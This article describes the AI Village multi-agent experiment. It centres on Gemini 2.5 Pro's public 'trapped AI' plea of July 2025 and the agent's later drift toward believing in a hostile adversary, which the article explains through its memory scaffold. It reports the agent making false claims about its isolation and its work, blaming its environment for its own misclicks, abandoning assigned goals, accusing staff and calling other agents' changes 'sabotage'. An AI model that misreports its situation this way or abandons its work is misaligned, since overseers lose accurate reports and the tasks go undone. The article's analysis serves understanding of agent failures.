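# Despair and "trapped AI" messages among agents in the AI Village

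## What the AI Village is and how its agents run

On 9 July 2025 the AI agent Gemini 2.5 Pro published a web page headed "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The agent blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" and asked anyone who could see the page for help, in a text quoted by the sociologist Mark Carrigan in *Why we need a machine sociology #5*. By then it had been running for eleven weeks alongside agents built on other companies' models. The episode raises the question of what running a group of agents for months can show that testing a single agent cannot.

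The AI Village is a public experiment in which language models from several companies each operate their own computer, talk in a shared group chat and pursue goals that the organisers set. AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage, has run it since April 2025, and anyone can watch the agents live or replay old sessions. An *agent* here is a language model running in a loop. It reads a description of its situation, takes one action with a tool, sees the result and continues. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that assembles this description, carries out the actions and stores the agent's notes. An agent's message that it is trapped or in despair does not by itself show whether it feels anything.

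### Origins and growth

The idea for the AI Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* for AI Digest, Kokotajlo proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each agent follow its own goal, and streaming it all. Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) dates the proposal to August 2024 and calls the Village a "qualitative benchmark". It was meant to reveal how agents cope without the neatly scoped problems that most benchmarks give them. Two of Kokotajlo's guesses about what might happen bear directly on the events of 2025 and 2026: that teams of agents might help each other recover from errors, and that some agents might become "increasingly erratic the longer they run".

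Sage began with four agents instead of 100. Two ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. In April 2025 they worked for about two hours each weekday on a single goal, which was to pick a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. They raised $1,984. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April. That June, Kokotajlo said the staff consisted of three people. He gave $100,000 so that the agents could run for longer.

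The Village's daily running time and number of agents have both grown in steps. AI Digest's timeline records a move to three hours a day on 18 July 2025 and to four on 22 October. Seven agents were running that summer and ten in the autumn, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (February 2026). By June 2026 the Village had over 15 agents, still running four hours a day, according to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*. Within a few weeks it had 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account for the magazine Asterisk in summer 2026. The organisers' figure from around the end of August, in *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, is also 27, plus 11 more in a side Village that is open to humans.

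Agents rarely leave the Village, because the organisers' policy is to keep them all and see what develops. The organisers have removed a few that could not use the tools or kept derailing the others, and some left when the company behind the model shut it down. A model from early 2025 can therefore end up working alongside models released more than a year later. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was still there in November 2026, with 2,038 active hours and 358,414 computer actions, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. With one exception, the Village has run a single copy of each model, so this is its only history of a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent.

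### One turn of the loop

Each agent has a Linux computer with internet access, an email account and, in the later setup, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. It can install any software it chooses. Staff give the agents their goal in a chat message, and now usually set a new one each Monday. Some early goals ran much longer, such as the 2025 charity fundraiser, which took 38 days according to AI Digest's timeline. Goals have included running a merchandise shop, reducing global poverty and giving each other therapy.

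A turn starts when the scaffold sends the model a prompt made up of text and images. According to Binksmith, the prompt begins with a passage the organisers wrote about the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. The agent's memory, which it wrote itself, comes next. The prompt ends with recent events: messages from the group chat, the agent's latest actions on its computer, and its thoughts as it took them.

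The model replies in a fixed format that selects one tool, which might type a line of text, click a point on the screen, or send a message to the chat. The Village's server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot, and includes it in a new prompt, and the model chooses again. Everything an agent does in the Village, including running a fundraising campaign or writing a plea for help, is a series of these steps. Between steps, the agent learns about its computer only from the tool's output and the screenshot.

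The agent's own past thoughts are part of the evidence it reads. If it wrote three turns ago that a button was broken, it rereads that sentence when it looks at the next screenshot.

### Memory

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever an agent knows about its past has to be in the prompt. A few hours of chat and computer work would fill the context window, which is the prompt's maximum length. To prevent this, the scaffold urges the agent about every 40 actions to use a tool called "consolidate". The agent then writes an entry recording what it chooses to keep, the scaffold appends the entry to the agent's memory file, and a new session begins. In that session, the agent sees the file but not most of the events it describes. Gemini 2.5 Pro has averaged 176 computer actions an hour, which works out to a consolidation roughly every 15 minutes.

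Files that only grow would eventually fill the context window too, so when a file passes a set length, the scaffold prompts the agent to rewrite all of it in fewer words. The organisers encourage agents to keep as much as they can and reject rewrites that are far too short. In May 2026, during a one-day goal on improving memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its file from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, and the scaffold rejected anything under 7,500. That detail comes from a model-written summary in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), but the summary quotes the refusal. In the same source, a staff member tells the agents that rewrites are uncommon and that they normally just add to the file.

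Entries therefore stay in memory by default, and neither step, as the organisers describe it, requires the agent to check whether an old entry is true before keeping it. Agents also forget things (one might drop the fact that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again), but Kozobarich finds it harder to correct a memory that keeps a conclusion without the doubt that originally came with it.

Agents also keep their memories from one goal to the next. If an agent notes during one project that its browser is broken, it will read that note at the start of the next project, even if the two are unrelated. Agents that the organisers retire can also come back later with their memory intact. Binksmith places the Village's agents among the longest-running continuous AI agents because of this persistent memory. It is also what most clearly distinguishes them from a model in an ordinary test, which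 starts with no memory of earlier work and stops when the task ends.

An agent's one way to look further back is to ask a search tool about a range of dates. A second model then reads the chat transcript for that period and answers. The tool is useful for recovering lost facts but less so for checking whether a reported fault was real, since the transcript shows what agents told each other and not what was on their screens.

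This description applies to the scaffold of mid-2026. The organisers have changed the prompts, tools and memory system over time, and AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) includes a dated log of the changes. The dataset does not include the code or the exact prompts, so an outside reader cannot reconstruct the exact input Gemini 2.5 Pro received in July 2025. It does contain around 1.14 million turns of computer use, most with screenshots, and about 123,000 chat messages. It counts 2 April 2025 as day 1, so 9 July is day 99. AI Digest warns researchers to treat an agent's narration as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

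### The group chat and the people around it

A message that one agent posts in the chat appears in the prompts of the other agents in the room, alongside their own goals and memories. Each agent has a separate computer, so the others normally can't see whether a fault it reports is real and must decide how much to believe the report.

At first all agents shared one room. Later the organisers usually split them between two, #best and #rest. #best holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds the others. Binksmith says the split is meant to let the organisers watch the strongest models interact without distraction from weaker ones, and compare how older and smaller models fare. On 25 May 2026 #best had four members, not including Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) records that staff put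 all the agents into a single room, #general, on 22 June 2026. Which agents shared a room therefore depends on the date, which makes it harder to trace a belief from one agent to another.

In the early months, human viewers could also write in the chat. They got agents unstuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. They also caught factual errors that the agents missed. Tekofsky writes that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up an email address for a donor and then tried to debug the failed message, a human had to point out that the address did not exist.

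The organisers' accounts differ on when the chat closed to viewers. Binksmith says it was open to them from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky says it closed midway through the merchandise competition, which ran from 26 June to mid-July. The difference matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro published its plea on 9 July, during the competition. Viewers could still have answered it in the chat that day if Binksmith's dates are right, but they may not have been able to if Tekofsky's are.

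Staff try not to intervene. In a typical 20-hour week in mid-2026, they sent one message to start a goal and one to four more to steer it. They make exceptions to pause the Village for technical repairs, to explain something about the scaffold that an agent could not reasonably have known, or to redirect agents that have strayed far from the goal, though they often let such agents continue to see what happens. The scaffold now also sends automatic reminders to idle agents.

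This restraint makes the Village informative about agents left to themselves, but it also means that an agent may hold a mistaken idea about its computer for days or weeks before any person intervenes. Agents have a helpdesk email address in their prompts, according to *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, but an agent that reads its mail in a browser has to send email with the same clicking and typing that it may be failing at.

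### Why clicking was hard

To click a button, an agent estimates the button's position from a screenshot, then writes that position as two pixel counts, one across and one down. The server clicks exactly there, so if the estimate is off by the width of a small icon, the click lands on empty space or on the neighbouring control. Here, a *misclick* means the agent's own error in operating the screen, including related slips such as typing into the wrong field.

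Misclicks are hard for an agent to recognize. If it aims at "Publish" and misses by a few pixels, no error message appears and the next screenshot looks just like the last one. The agent has a record of having clicked "Publish" and a picture in which nothing has happened, but a faulty website or a slow page would produce the same evidence. A person would move the mouse, watch the pointer and see the problem at once, but the agent works from still pictures, one per action. Mistakes in terminal commands are easier to notice, because a failed command usually returns a line of text describing the error.

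Models of early 2025 were bad at operating a screen. Tekofsky reckoned that footage of agents trying and failing to press buttons could fill hours, and Tekofsky's review of the year names screen operation as a weak point of that generation in particular. The general-purpose scaffold may have made things worse, since a tool built for one website could have spared the agents much of the clicking. The organisers tested their scaffold by running a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different one for four months, and noticed no major difference in competence. This is some evidence that the scaffold didn't hold back later models, but it is little evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model from another company that had specific trouble clicking on its targets.

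The organisers came to treat that difficulty as a Gemini trait. All agents get nearly the same instructions, but the prompts for Gemini agents carry two extra rules, which Binksmith reproduces. One tells the agent always to look up an element's pixel coordinates with a dedicated tool before clicking on it. The other forbids more than one tool call in a single response, such as a click followed by typing. This gives the agent a chance to check that the click landed before it types, since otherwise the text may go in the wrong place.

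Newer models have largely overcome this. OpenAI introduced *GPT-6 Astra* in 2026 as a new frontier in computer use. Gemini 2.5 Pro has not benefited, because the Village still runs the same 2025 model.

Some complaints about the environment were right. An editor's note to *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, a first-person account of the merchandise competition, attributes most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's "bugs" to misclicks and wrongly filled fields, but also reports a real fault in its terminal scaffolding at one point. Gemini therefore had some real evidence of breakage along with many errors of its own, and no easy way to tell them apart. During the competition, it spent most of two weeks failing to list any products for sale.

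## The "trapped AI" message of July 2025

Two weeks before it published the plea, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already asked for technical help in public. Staff had given the agents no task that week. AI Digest's *Holiday*, a summary of 19 to 25 June 2025 written by a Claude model, says the trouble began on day 83 (23 June), when Gemini's clicks stopped registering and its terminal froze. The next day, Gemini could not get into its Google account. It asked Google for support on Twitter and included the account's password in the tweet. Twitter suspended Gemini immediately.

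Gemini explained afterwards that the password was meant to prove it was the rightful owner and that Google was wrongly rejecting the login. Gemini called this logic "deeply flawed". The reasoning was bad, but Gemini was writing about a specific problem to someone who might fix it. The other agents accepted its account of the problem. Claude Opus 4 sent the Village's helpdesk an urgent email, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted on Gemini's behalf and later corrected the syntax of Gemini's terminal commands.

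Gemini then spent days working on the browser from the command line. It downloaded and searched the Firefox source code, traced the problem to the component that draws web pages, and on day 85 turned off hardware acceleration in the settings. According to the summary, this restored the browser completely. AI Digest warns that the model that writes these summaries cannot see inside the agents' computer sessions, so the fault may have been real, or the summary may only repeat what Gemini told the chat. Either way, when Gemini began its next goal the following day, it had just reported a broken machine and apparently been right.

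### The merchandise competition

On 26 June (day 86) Binksmith told the four agents (Gemini, Opus, Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) to each open a merchandise shop and compete to make the most profit by 15 July (day 105). They used print-on-demand companies, which print a design on a shirt only after a customer orders it. Gemini chose Printful and planned to sell a design of a neural network blooming like a flower. Viewers then flooded the chat with invented market news about squirrels, Japanese bears and goldfish, and Gemini switched to a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print.

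Gemini's complaints started on the first day. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, its retrospective on the competition, it blames Firefox's password manager for blocking Printful's sign-up form. After that, Printful's "Publish" button did nothing. On day 91, a painting program called XPaint kept opening whenever Gemini tried to proceed. On day 98, Gemini could not open the folder that held its designs. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, another model-written summary, also reports that upload windows froze and that Gmail merged subject lines into the recipient field.

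Some of these look a lot like misclicks. If a painting program opens every time an agent clicks on something else, the agent is probably hitting the program's icon. A subject line ends up in the recipient field when the agent starts typing before moving to the next field.

Opus also made this kind of mistake. It spent over 75 minutes on a "Create store" button it thought was broken, checking the browser's developer console and trying other platforms. On day 90 (30 June) a chat user called paleink pointed out that the shop's name was too long. Opus shortened it, opened the shop and reported a sale the same day.

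Staff then closed the chat to viewers to see how the agents would do without human advice. The organisers' accounts differ on when this happened, but on 16 July Binksmith told the agents that staff had "re-opened up the chat" to viewers, in a message reproduced on AI Digest's *Holiday* page for that week. This is strong evidence that the chat was closed during the competition, so viewers almost certainly could not answer Gemini there on 9 July.

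The organisers' blog, AI Village, links the two events, saying that Gemini "started breaking down" once humans could no longer write in the chat. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini tweeted its password in June, when the chat was still open. But the closure removed the kind of help that had rescued Opus. Until early July, a stranger with a working mouse could tell an agent that the button was fine.

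### What Gemini wrote

On day 99, Gemini complained at 18:08 that Gmail's interface had failed, and by 18:15 the plea was online. Sessions in those weeks seem to have begun at about 18:00, so Gemini had been working for about 15 minutes. That is too short a time to develop a belief in total system failure from nothing, so Gemini must have carried most of it over from earlier days.

The memory system at the time made this easy. Binksmith said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast recorded just before the competition started, that an agent could add a line to its memory after every chat message and every computer session. Tekofsky reports that Gemini used its memory during the competition to log one interface error after another, and so came to expect that the next misclick would be a system bug too. Binksmith said on the podcast that he would have guessed agents would write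 down their own weaknesses and find ways around them, but that he had seen little of this.

Gemini posted the plea on Telegraph, a site where anyone can publish a page instantly without verifying an email address. Carrigan quotes it at greatest length in *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs*. Gemini addresses "anyone who can see this", introduces itself as an agent in the AI Village competition, and calls the page "a last resort, a message in a bottle". It later says it hopes to reach someone from AI Digest or from the community that follows the Village.

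In the message, Gemini 2.5 Pro claims that "catastrophic system failures" have left it unable to create a product to compete with or to contact the administrators for help in the normal way. It says its virtual machine, the simulated computer it works on, is in "advanced, cascading failure". It also says its competitors are "pulling further and further ahead", and insists that its own strategy and effort are not to blame. It asks for "human intervention" and signs off "Sincerely, Gemini 2.5 Pro".

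In the passages that Carrigan quotes, Gemini asks for a repaired computer so that it can go back to selling T-shirts. It does not object there to the competition, to the Village or to how anyone has treated it. The word "trapped" in the title suggests an AI that wants to be let out, which nothing in these passages supports.

Some of Gemini's claims were false when it made them. It called itself "completely isolated" while it shared a chat with three other agents. It also wrote that it could not reach the administrators, but it had already emailed the helpdesk and received an answer, which, according to the editors of its retrospective, it had ignored.

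### The staff visit and the result

The next day, 10 July, two people whom Gemini calls its human administrators, Zak and Larissa, stepped in. Zak concluded that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places because it was misusing the tool for looking up pixel coordinates. Binksmith had explained on the podcast that Anthropic's models didn't use this tool because they were good at judging positions on a screen.

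Staff also restarted the whole system the same day, so it is hard to say which measure helped. AI Village credits a "pep talk" with getting through to Gemini, and calls the visit possibly the first AI mental health intervention in history. AI Village's later account, *Saving Gemini*, describes staff as "fixing Gemini's computer and talking with it". The talk contradicted Gemini's belief that its computer was broken, while the restart was, if anything, consistent with that belief, since people restart computers that don't work.

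The practical effect was quick. The editors write that Gemini uploaded its shirt with five days to spare, which puts the upload on about the day of the visit. Its Printful shop had been open for roughly a week by then, so Gemini already had a shop when it wrote that it could not create a product, and it was about a day away from having something to sell.

Binksmith went through the Printful accounts and announced the results on 16 July. Opus won with $126 profit from 24 orders. Sonnet made $68 and o3 $39, with eight orders each. Gemini came last with $22 from four orders.

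AI Digest's summary of the competition contradicts this, claiming that Gemini "never successfully listed a single product" and could only watch on the final day. The Printful accounts are clearly the better evidence. Gemini itself was surprised to hear of its four sales, and the summary's error shows how a model that reads the chat but never sees the screens will pick up what Gemini believed had happened along with the facts.

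### Gemini's account and the corrections

Gemini wrote its retrospective after the competition, and the organisers published it with very light edits and their own notes interspersed. Their corrections and Binksmith's figures change much of the account.

| Gemini's account | Correction |
|---|---|
| Firefox's password manager blocked the sign-up form | The password manager was "innocent" |
| Printful, the file system and the browser failed one after another | Most of these "bugs" were misclicks and wrongly filled fields |
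| The terminal broke | The terminal scaffolding did have a fault at one point |
| Gmail's failure left it unable to ask for help | It had already emailed the helpdesk and ignored the reply |
| It raced to list the shirt with a day left, and settled on Redbubble, a rival platform | The shirt was on Printful with five days left, and the Redbubble attempt apparently failed |
| The shop was a "ghost town" | It had four orders |

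The organisers built the scaffold, so they have some interest in blaming the agent. But they also had the screenshots, and they admitted a fault of their own, though they give no date for it. If the terminal failed on day 98 or 99, at least one complaint in the plea was accurate, and Gemini hit a real malfunction after two weeks of imagined ones. An agent whose memory was already full of bug reports would have found that very convincing.

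The correction had only a limited effect on Gemini. In its retrospective, Gemini repeats Zak's diagnosis that its own clicks had caused the trouble, and calls the experience humbling. But in the next paragraph it blames "more bugs on other platforms" for its move to Redbubble, and it closes by joking that it might donate its $22 to a browser stability project.

### What the group contributed

Gemini's tone, at least, did not depend on the Village. That same summer, users posted screenshots of Gemini berating itself mid-task with no other agents involved. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) describes one from June in which Gemini called itself a fool who could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code it had written. Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI Studio product, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug". Nathan Labenz, who hosted the podcast with Binksmith, had also heard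 reports of Gemini 2.5 going into a "distress mode" before the competition had really begun.

But Gemini blamed itself in Engadget's example, while in the Village it blamed its environment and kept doing so for two weeks. Its lasting memory explains the persistence fairly well, and an agent working alone could have that too. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have developed the same habit or whether it came from this copy's particular history, which can't be determined from a single copy.

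The most obvious thing the group added was competition. Opus was announcing its sales in the chat while Gemini was failing to publish a shirt, and Gemini's plea mentioned that its rivals were pulling ahead. It is much less clear whether the rivalry also made the breakdown more likely, since the June episode took place during a holiday, with nothing to win.

The case of o3 also counts against rivalry as the main cause. It opened its shop only around day 98, several days after Gemini. Moderation software on Reddit, a discussion site, removed all its posts, and it believed to the end that it had sold nothing. In Thing of Things' interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky, the organiser, recalls that when o3 was the only agent without a shop, it started helping its competitors, but so ineffectively that the help was hard to tell from sabotage. o3 faced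 the same contest and visible rivals as Gemini and was further behind for part of the time, yet none of these accounts mentions a plea from it. The difference seems to lie mostly in the model, or in what each agent had written in its memory.

Three other agents were reading Gemini's reports in the shared chat, but none of the published accounts shows one of them telling Gemini during the competition that its computer was fine. They could not see its screen, and they were making the same mistake themselves. According to AI Digest's summary, the agents repeatedly found "bugs" that were their own misclicks, and they kept sharing technical fixes even after Binksmith had told them to compete. With every agent reporting bugs, another report from Gemini would have looked normal. In June, too, Opus and Sonnet had responded to Gemini's trouble by passing on the alarm.

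Gemini may also have got the idea of publishing its plea on Telegraph from Opus. After day 93 Opus discovered that Telegraph needed no email verification, and it published more than 25 marketing articles there. o3 published on Telegraph as well. Gemini was in the same chat, had just given up on Gmail and needed a site where it could post without email. The link to Opus is still conjecture, because neither Gemini in its retrospective nor the organisers in their accounts said where the idea came from, and Gemini's training data could have included information about Telegraph anyway. The Village's dataset might show where the idea came from. If it did come from Opus, the public saw the plea only because of Opus's advertising, and Gemini might otherwise have kept complaining in the chat.

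### A request for help or a story

The message can be read as a practical request sent to the wrong place. Agents in the Village often had to contact staff. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that agents locked out of their Google accounts would post in the chat repeatedly, email the helpdesk and get other agents to email it too. On this reading, a public web page was the next thing to try after email failed, as the tweet to Google had been in June. The content fits this reading, since Gemini says who it is, names the people who could help, and asks for something they could do. The request also worked, in that staff turned up the next day and Gemini went back to its shop.

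The other reading is that Gemini had started playing a character. A language model continues the text it is given, and by day 99 that text included two weeks of Gemini's own reports of disaster. The essay *llms roleplay characters* describes how a model fills in a character from a few traits. Anthropic trained Claude to be kind, ethical and curious, and Claude added a home in San Francisco and a favourite film by itself. A lone competitor on a failing machine is also a character, and its next actions are roughly predictable from fiction. Tekofsky leans towards this reading in Thing of Things, saying that Gemini "got into a fairly dramatic persona".

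In a parallel case from the same competition, a chat user suggested that Opus play a "dark overlord", and Opus kept announcing the rise of its empire for days, until Binksmith asked it to stop. So agents in this setup could take up a dramatic role and keep playing it. However, Opus started from a user's suggestion, and nobody is known to have suggested despair to Gemini.

The helpdesk's reply is the best evidence for choosing between the two readings. An agent that needed help and had asked for it by email should have looked for an answer, but Gemini instead announced publicly that it could not contact anyone. This favours the story reading, since a reply from the helpdesk would have contradicted the story. But Gemini was also having trouble with Gmail and with keeping track of its own situation, so it may not have opened the inbox or remembered that it was waiting for a reply. The editors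 say Gemini "ignored" the reply, which could mean either that it never opened it or that it read it and passed over it.

Telegraph also looks like an odd choice for a practical request. A new page there has no audience until someone shares the link, so "message in a bottle" was an accurate description of the method. The agent could have made the request in the chat, which staff were reading.

Carrigan warns against treating such a text as a reliable account of what failed or as the expression of a desperate inner state. He suggests that the model may simply have selected a trope that is still taking shape. He adds that if the plea ends up in training data as an example of what language models do when they get stuck, later models become more likely to do the same. Programs built on language models had posted to the public internet before, but Carrigan's list of earlier cases includes bots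 that people had set up to post, whereas Gemini had instructions to sell merchandise.

The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings better than either alone. The request was practical, but the claims of total isolation and cascading failure went well beyond what Gemini had seen, and the story explains those claims.

Gemini's behavior a week later suggests that its drama was less durable than its belief that the software was broken. On day 107, with the competition over and viewers back in the chat, Gemini emailed the helpdesk about "critical" issues on Printful, where a "Continue" button did not work. This time it used the proper channel and published no plea. Paleink, the user who had solved Opus's problem in June, found the cause. As AI Digest recounts, Gemini had been trying to price its shirts below what Printful charged to make them.

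## From bug reports to a hostile adversary: Gemini 2.5 Pro from July 2025 to June 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro kept finding bugs after the merchandise competition. In July 2025 it believed they came from a broken computer, but by June 2026 it believed that an intelligent enemy was attacking it through the computer. According to AI Village, this single copy of the model had run for over 1,400 hours by early July 2026, so a test of a few hours would have caught at most one stage of the change.

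### The keeper of the bugs

Staff gave the agents a free week at the end of August 2025. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents spent most of it writing up "platform bugs" that were probably their own mistakes. The next week's goal was a debating tournament, but Gemini kept trying to file a "State of the Platform" report about catastrophic failures instead, according to AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges*. When it had trouble filing the report, it took that as further proof that the platform was unstable. One message from that week, apparently Gemini's, ends "Now, I wait for a response from the human administrators."

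When something blocked Gemini, it would post near-identical messages containing "I will wait", hundreds of them in all, according to AI Digest's model-written profile of the agent. In one message it announced that it was in a loop and added, "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait." The repetition may be partly mechanical, since each "I will wait" in Gemini's prompt makes another one more likely. In the autumn, when the agents' goal was to help each other overcome recurring problems, Gemini stopped for a while and managed more than 175 minutes of productive silence, according to AI Digest's *Give each other therapy*.

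Gemini did blame itself for the loops. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, field notes from February 2026 by two outside observers, Kozobarich and Horwitz, quotes Gemini describing a compulsion "capable of co-opting my conscious attempts at self-correction" after it failed to break out of one. When a click failed, though, it usually blamed the software. This may be because Gemini could see its repeated messages in the chat under its own name, while a misclick left no sign that the error was its own.

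Helplessness, self-blame and blame of the system probably overlapped in 2025. Gemini had already blamed a broken environment in its July plea, and it could have written the message about the compulsion at any time before February 2026.

Kozobarich and Horwitz call Gemini the Village's self-appointed "Bug Czar". Gemini clicked badly, and each failed click gave it another bug to list. It once led the other agents in a week of debugging, and they documented 26 bugs. In November 2025, when each agent had to start a blog on the newsletter site Substack, Gemini used its blog to document platform failures, according to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025). Kozobarich and Horwitz counted 17 posts, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

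Gemini also named the failures, including the "Paperclip-Labyrinth", "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell", and the "chat-to-calculator bug". The last began when Gemini saw a nonexistent chat icon on its toolbar, clicked on it, and opened the calculator. Kozobarich and Horwitz add that Gemini imagined receiving messages through this nonexistent chat while using the real one to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

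"Schrödinger's Repository" had a little more basis in fact. During the Substack goal, several agents looked up the history of their shared code and really did see different versions. There is probably an ordinary explanation that doesn't involve a fault in the platform, though AI Digest describes this as a profound discovery in its summary. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, which contains only the changes it has downloaded. o3 had also been editing a file in a duplicate folder, so its fixes never reached the shared version.

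### The atlas and the chess tournament

In the second week of December 2025, the agents could choose their own goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on an "Atlas of Friction" with Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that had joined on 19 November, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) lists entries including "The Toast Blockade", "The Dock Trap" and "Search Bar Resistance". A toast is a small pop-up notice, and a dock is a row of program icons. "The Dock Trap" sounds a lot like the misclick that kept opening a painting program in July.

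Gemini gave up the atlas on 9 December, after a staff member told the agents that most such problems were their own input errors. But the failures continued. The next day it began trying to get a web page file from another agent. It tried email, shared links and command-line download tools, one of which was not installed. It got the file after two and a half days, on 12 December, when Gemini 3 Pro pasted it into the chat in 24 pieces.

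The following Monday, staff set the agents to play a chess tournament on the site Lichess. Nearly all of them mistook their own errors for bugs in the site. Claude Opus 4.5 spent 28 consecutive sessions failing to make a single move by clicking. It then switched to sending moves as typed commands and had made 91 moves by the end of the week, according to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*.

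On 19 December, the last day of the tournament, Gemini wrote to the helpdesk about "game-breaking bugs". Staff replied that the tournament was nearly over and it could just do its best with workarounds. Gemini accused them of not taking its report seriously, called their conduct "deeply disappointing" and withdrew. It stayed on as a self-described historian. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it compared itself to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

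Ten days after writing off its atlas, Gemini used its final bulletin to cite Opus's 91 moves on a chess site as an "irrefutable monument to the platform's complete collapse", though another agent making that many moves was good evidence that the site worked.

The quarrel with the helpdesk also led Gemini to hold the staff partly responsible for its problems. In July, it had appealed to them as people who could rescue it. Now it accused them of neglect, though that is a much less serious charge than attack.

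### The adversary

By February 2026, Gemini was complaining that its environment was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than those of its peers and referring to "adaptive security barriers", according to Kozobarich and Horwitz. The complaint need not imply an enemy, since people call a desert hostile without thinking that it means them harm. The reference to adaptive barriers comes closer to implying one, because something has to adapt them.

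Misclicks could have produced both impressions. An agent that clicks inaccurately keeps doing so when it moves to another website, so the obstacles seem to follow it. Other agents in the chat were reporting that they had finished the same tasks, and a platform that was simply broken should have held them up too. If Gemini ruled out its own clicking, the remaining explanations were a fault in its particular machine or something that was singling it out. This is conjecture, but if it is right, the other agents' success helped the belief grow, because an agent working alone would have had no one to compare itself with.

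Sometime in 2026, Gemini wrote the "Hostile Environment Manifesto". According to AI Village, it logs "irrefutable proof" of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system". Gemini also built a simulation that lets visitors experience such an environment. Its computer must have worked at least some of the time for it to make both.

No published source dates Gemini's shift from describing a hostile environment to describing an adversary. AI Digest records that Gemini kept repeating "the watch is unbroken", and that on 22 June 2026 another agent told it this had been its phrase "for weeks now". The watch therefore began in early June at the latest. Kozobarich and Horwitz's notes from February describe a sense of persecution but no single intelligent enemy, so the shift probably came between February and early June, a period that published accounts of Gemini cover only thinly.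 AI Digest's profile also mentions that Gemini called harmless pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) "sabotage". This could have been an intermediate step, in which Gemini suspected other agents, or it could have come after the Manifesto.

A researcher could search the Village's dataset for the first memory entry in which Gemini mentions an adversary. The dataset holds about 165,000 entries that agents wrote to their memories, according to AI Digest. The researcher would also have to check the scaffold's change log, because a new prompt or memory rule might have shifted Gemini's language at the same time.

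In the week before 22 June, the agents outside the room for the strongest models had the goal "Beat as Many Games as You Can!". Gemini was supposed to play *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a text adventure, but never did. According to AI Digest's model-written summary, it logged 58 "systemic hostile attacks" on its environment. It is unclear whether Gemini numbered the attacks itself or the summarising model counted them. Binksmith writes that the Village was then running 20 hours a week, so 58 attacks would average about three an hour.

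Gemini tried to install Hyphanet, a peer-to-peer network designed to resist censorship, to publish "the Manifesto" there. When the installation ran into problems, Gemini blamed a "Total System Lockdown".

The plan shows how much the belief had come to direct Gemini's actions. In July 2025 it posted its plea on an ordinary public web page and asked staff to repair its computer so that it could sell a T-shirt. By June 2026 it had dropped the assigned goal and was looking for a way to publish that its enemy could not block. Its waiting had also changed, from the idleness of "I will wait" to a sentry's job of keeping an unbroken watch.

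### How memory can turn a misclick into a fact

The memory system offers a plausible account of how Gemini got from a missed button to a settled belief. It goes roughly like this:

1. Gemini misses a button and writes in its thoughts that the button may be unresponsive.
2. When it consolidates, it records that the button is unresponsive. The "may" has gone, and the new entry does not include the screenshots that would let Gemini check it.
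3. In the next session, Gemini reads this entry as something it already knows, before it has tried the button again.
4. Gemini misses another button. It now has a known fault to explain the miss, so it records a recurring problem.
5. When Gemini has to shorten its memory file, several doubtful incidents become one general statement, such as that the platform is unstable.

Agents still have a good chance of catching the mistake before the second step. Kozobarich finds that they often do so within a session, when they can compare their beliefs with the log of their actions. DeepSeek-V3.2 described what happens afterwards: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

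Names would make the last step worse. A label like "Atlas of Friction" stands for dozens of incidents in three words, so an agent can easily keep it when shortening its memory file. Descriptions of the incidents take up far more room, so the agent is more likely to cut them, even though a second look might have shown that they were misclicks.

Tekofsky's account of the merchandise competition fits this outline. For the adversary of 2026, the outline is inferred from how the scaffold works, and nobody has published the series of memory entries that would show it happening.

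An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from Gemini's logs, shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its environment is broken, which is odds of 1 to 9. After a failed click, the agent should multiply these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of such a failure in a broken environment divided by its probability in a working one. If the agent thinks a failure is twice as likely in a broken environment, each failure doubles the odds, and five failures multiply them by 32.

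Now suppose the agent writes each failure into its memory, reads it in a later session, and counts it again as new. Five failures then count as ten, so the odds double ten times.

| How the agent treats five failures | Odds, broken to working | Probability that the environment is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely if broken, each counted once | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| Twice as likely if broken, each counted again from memory | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
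| Equally likely either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |

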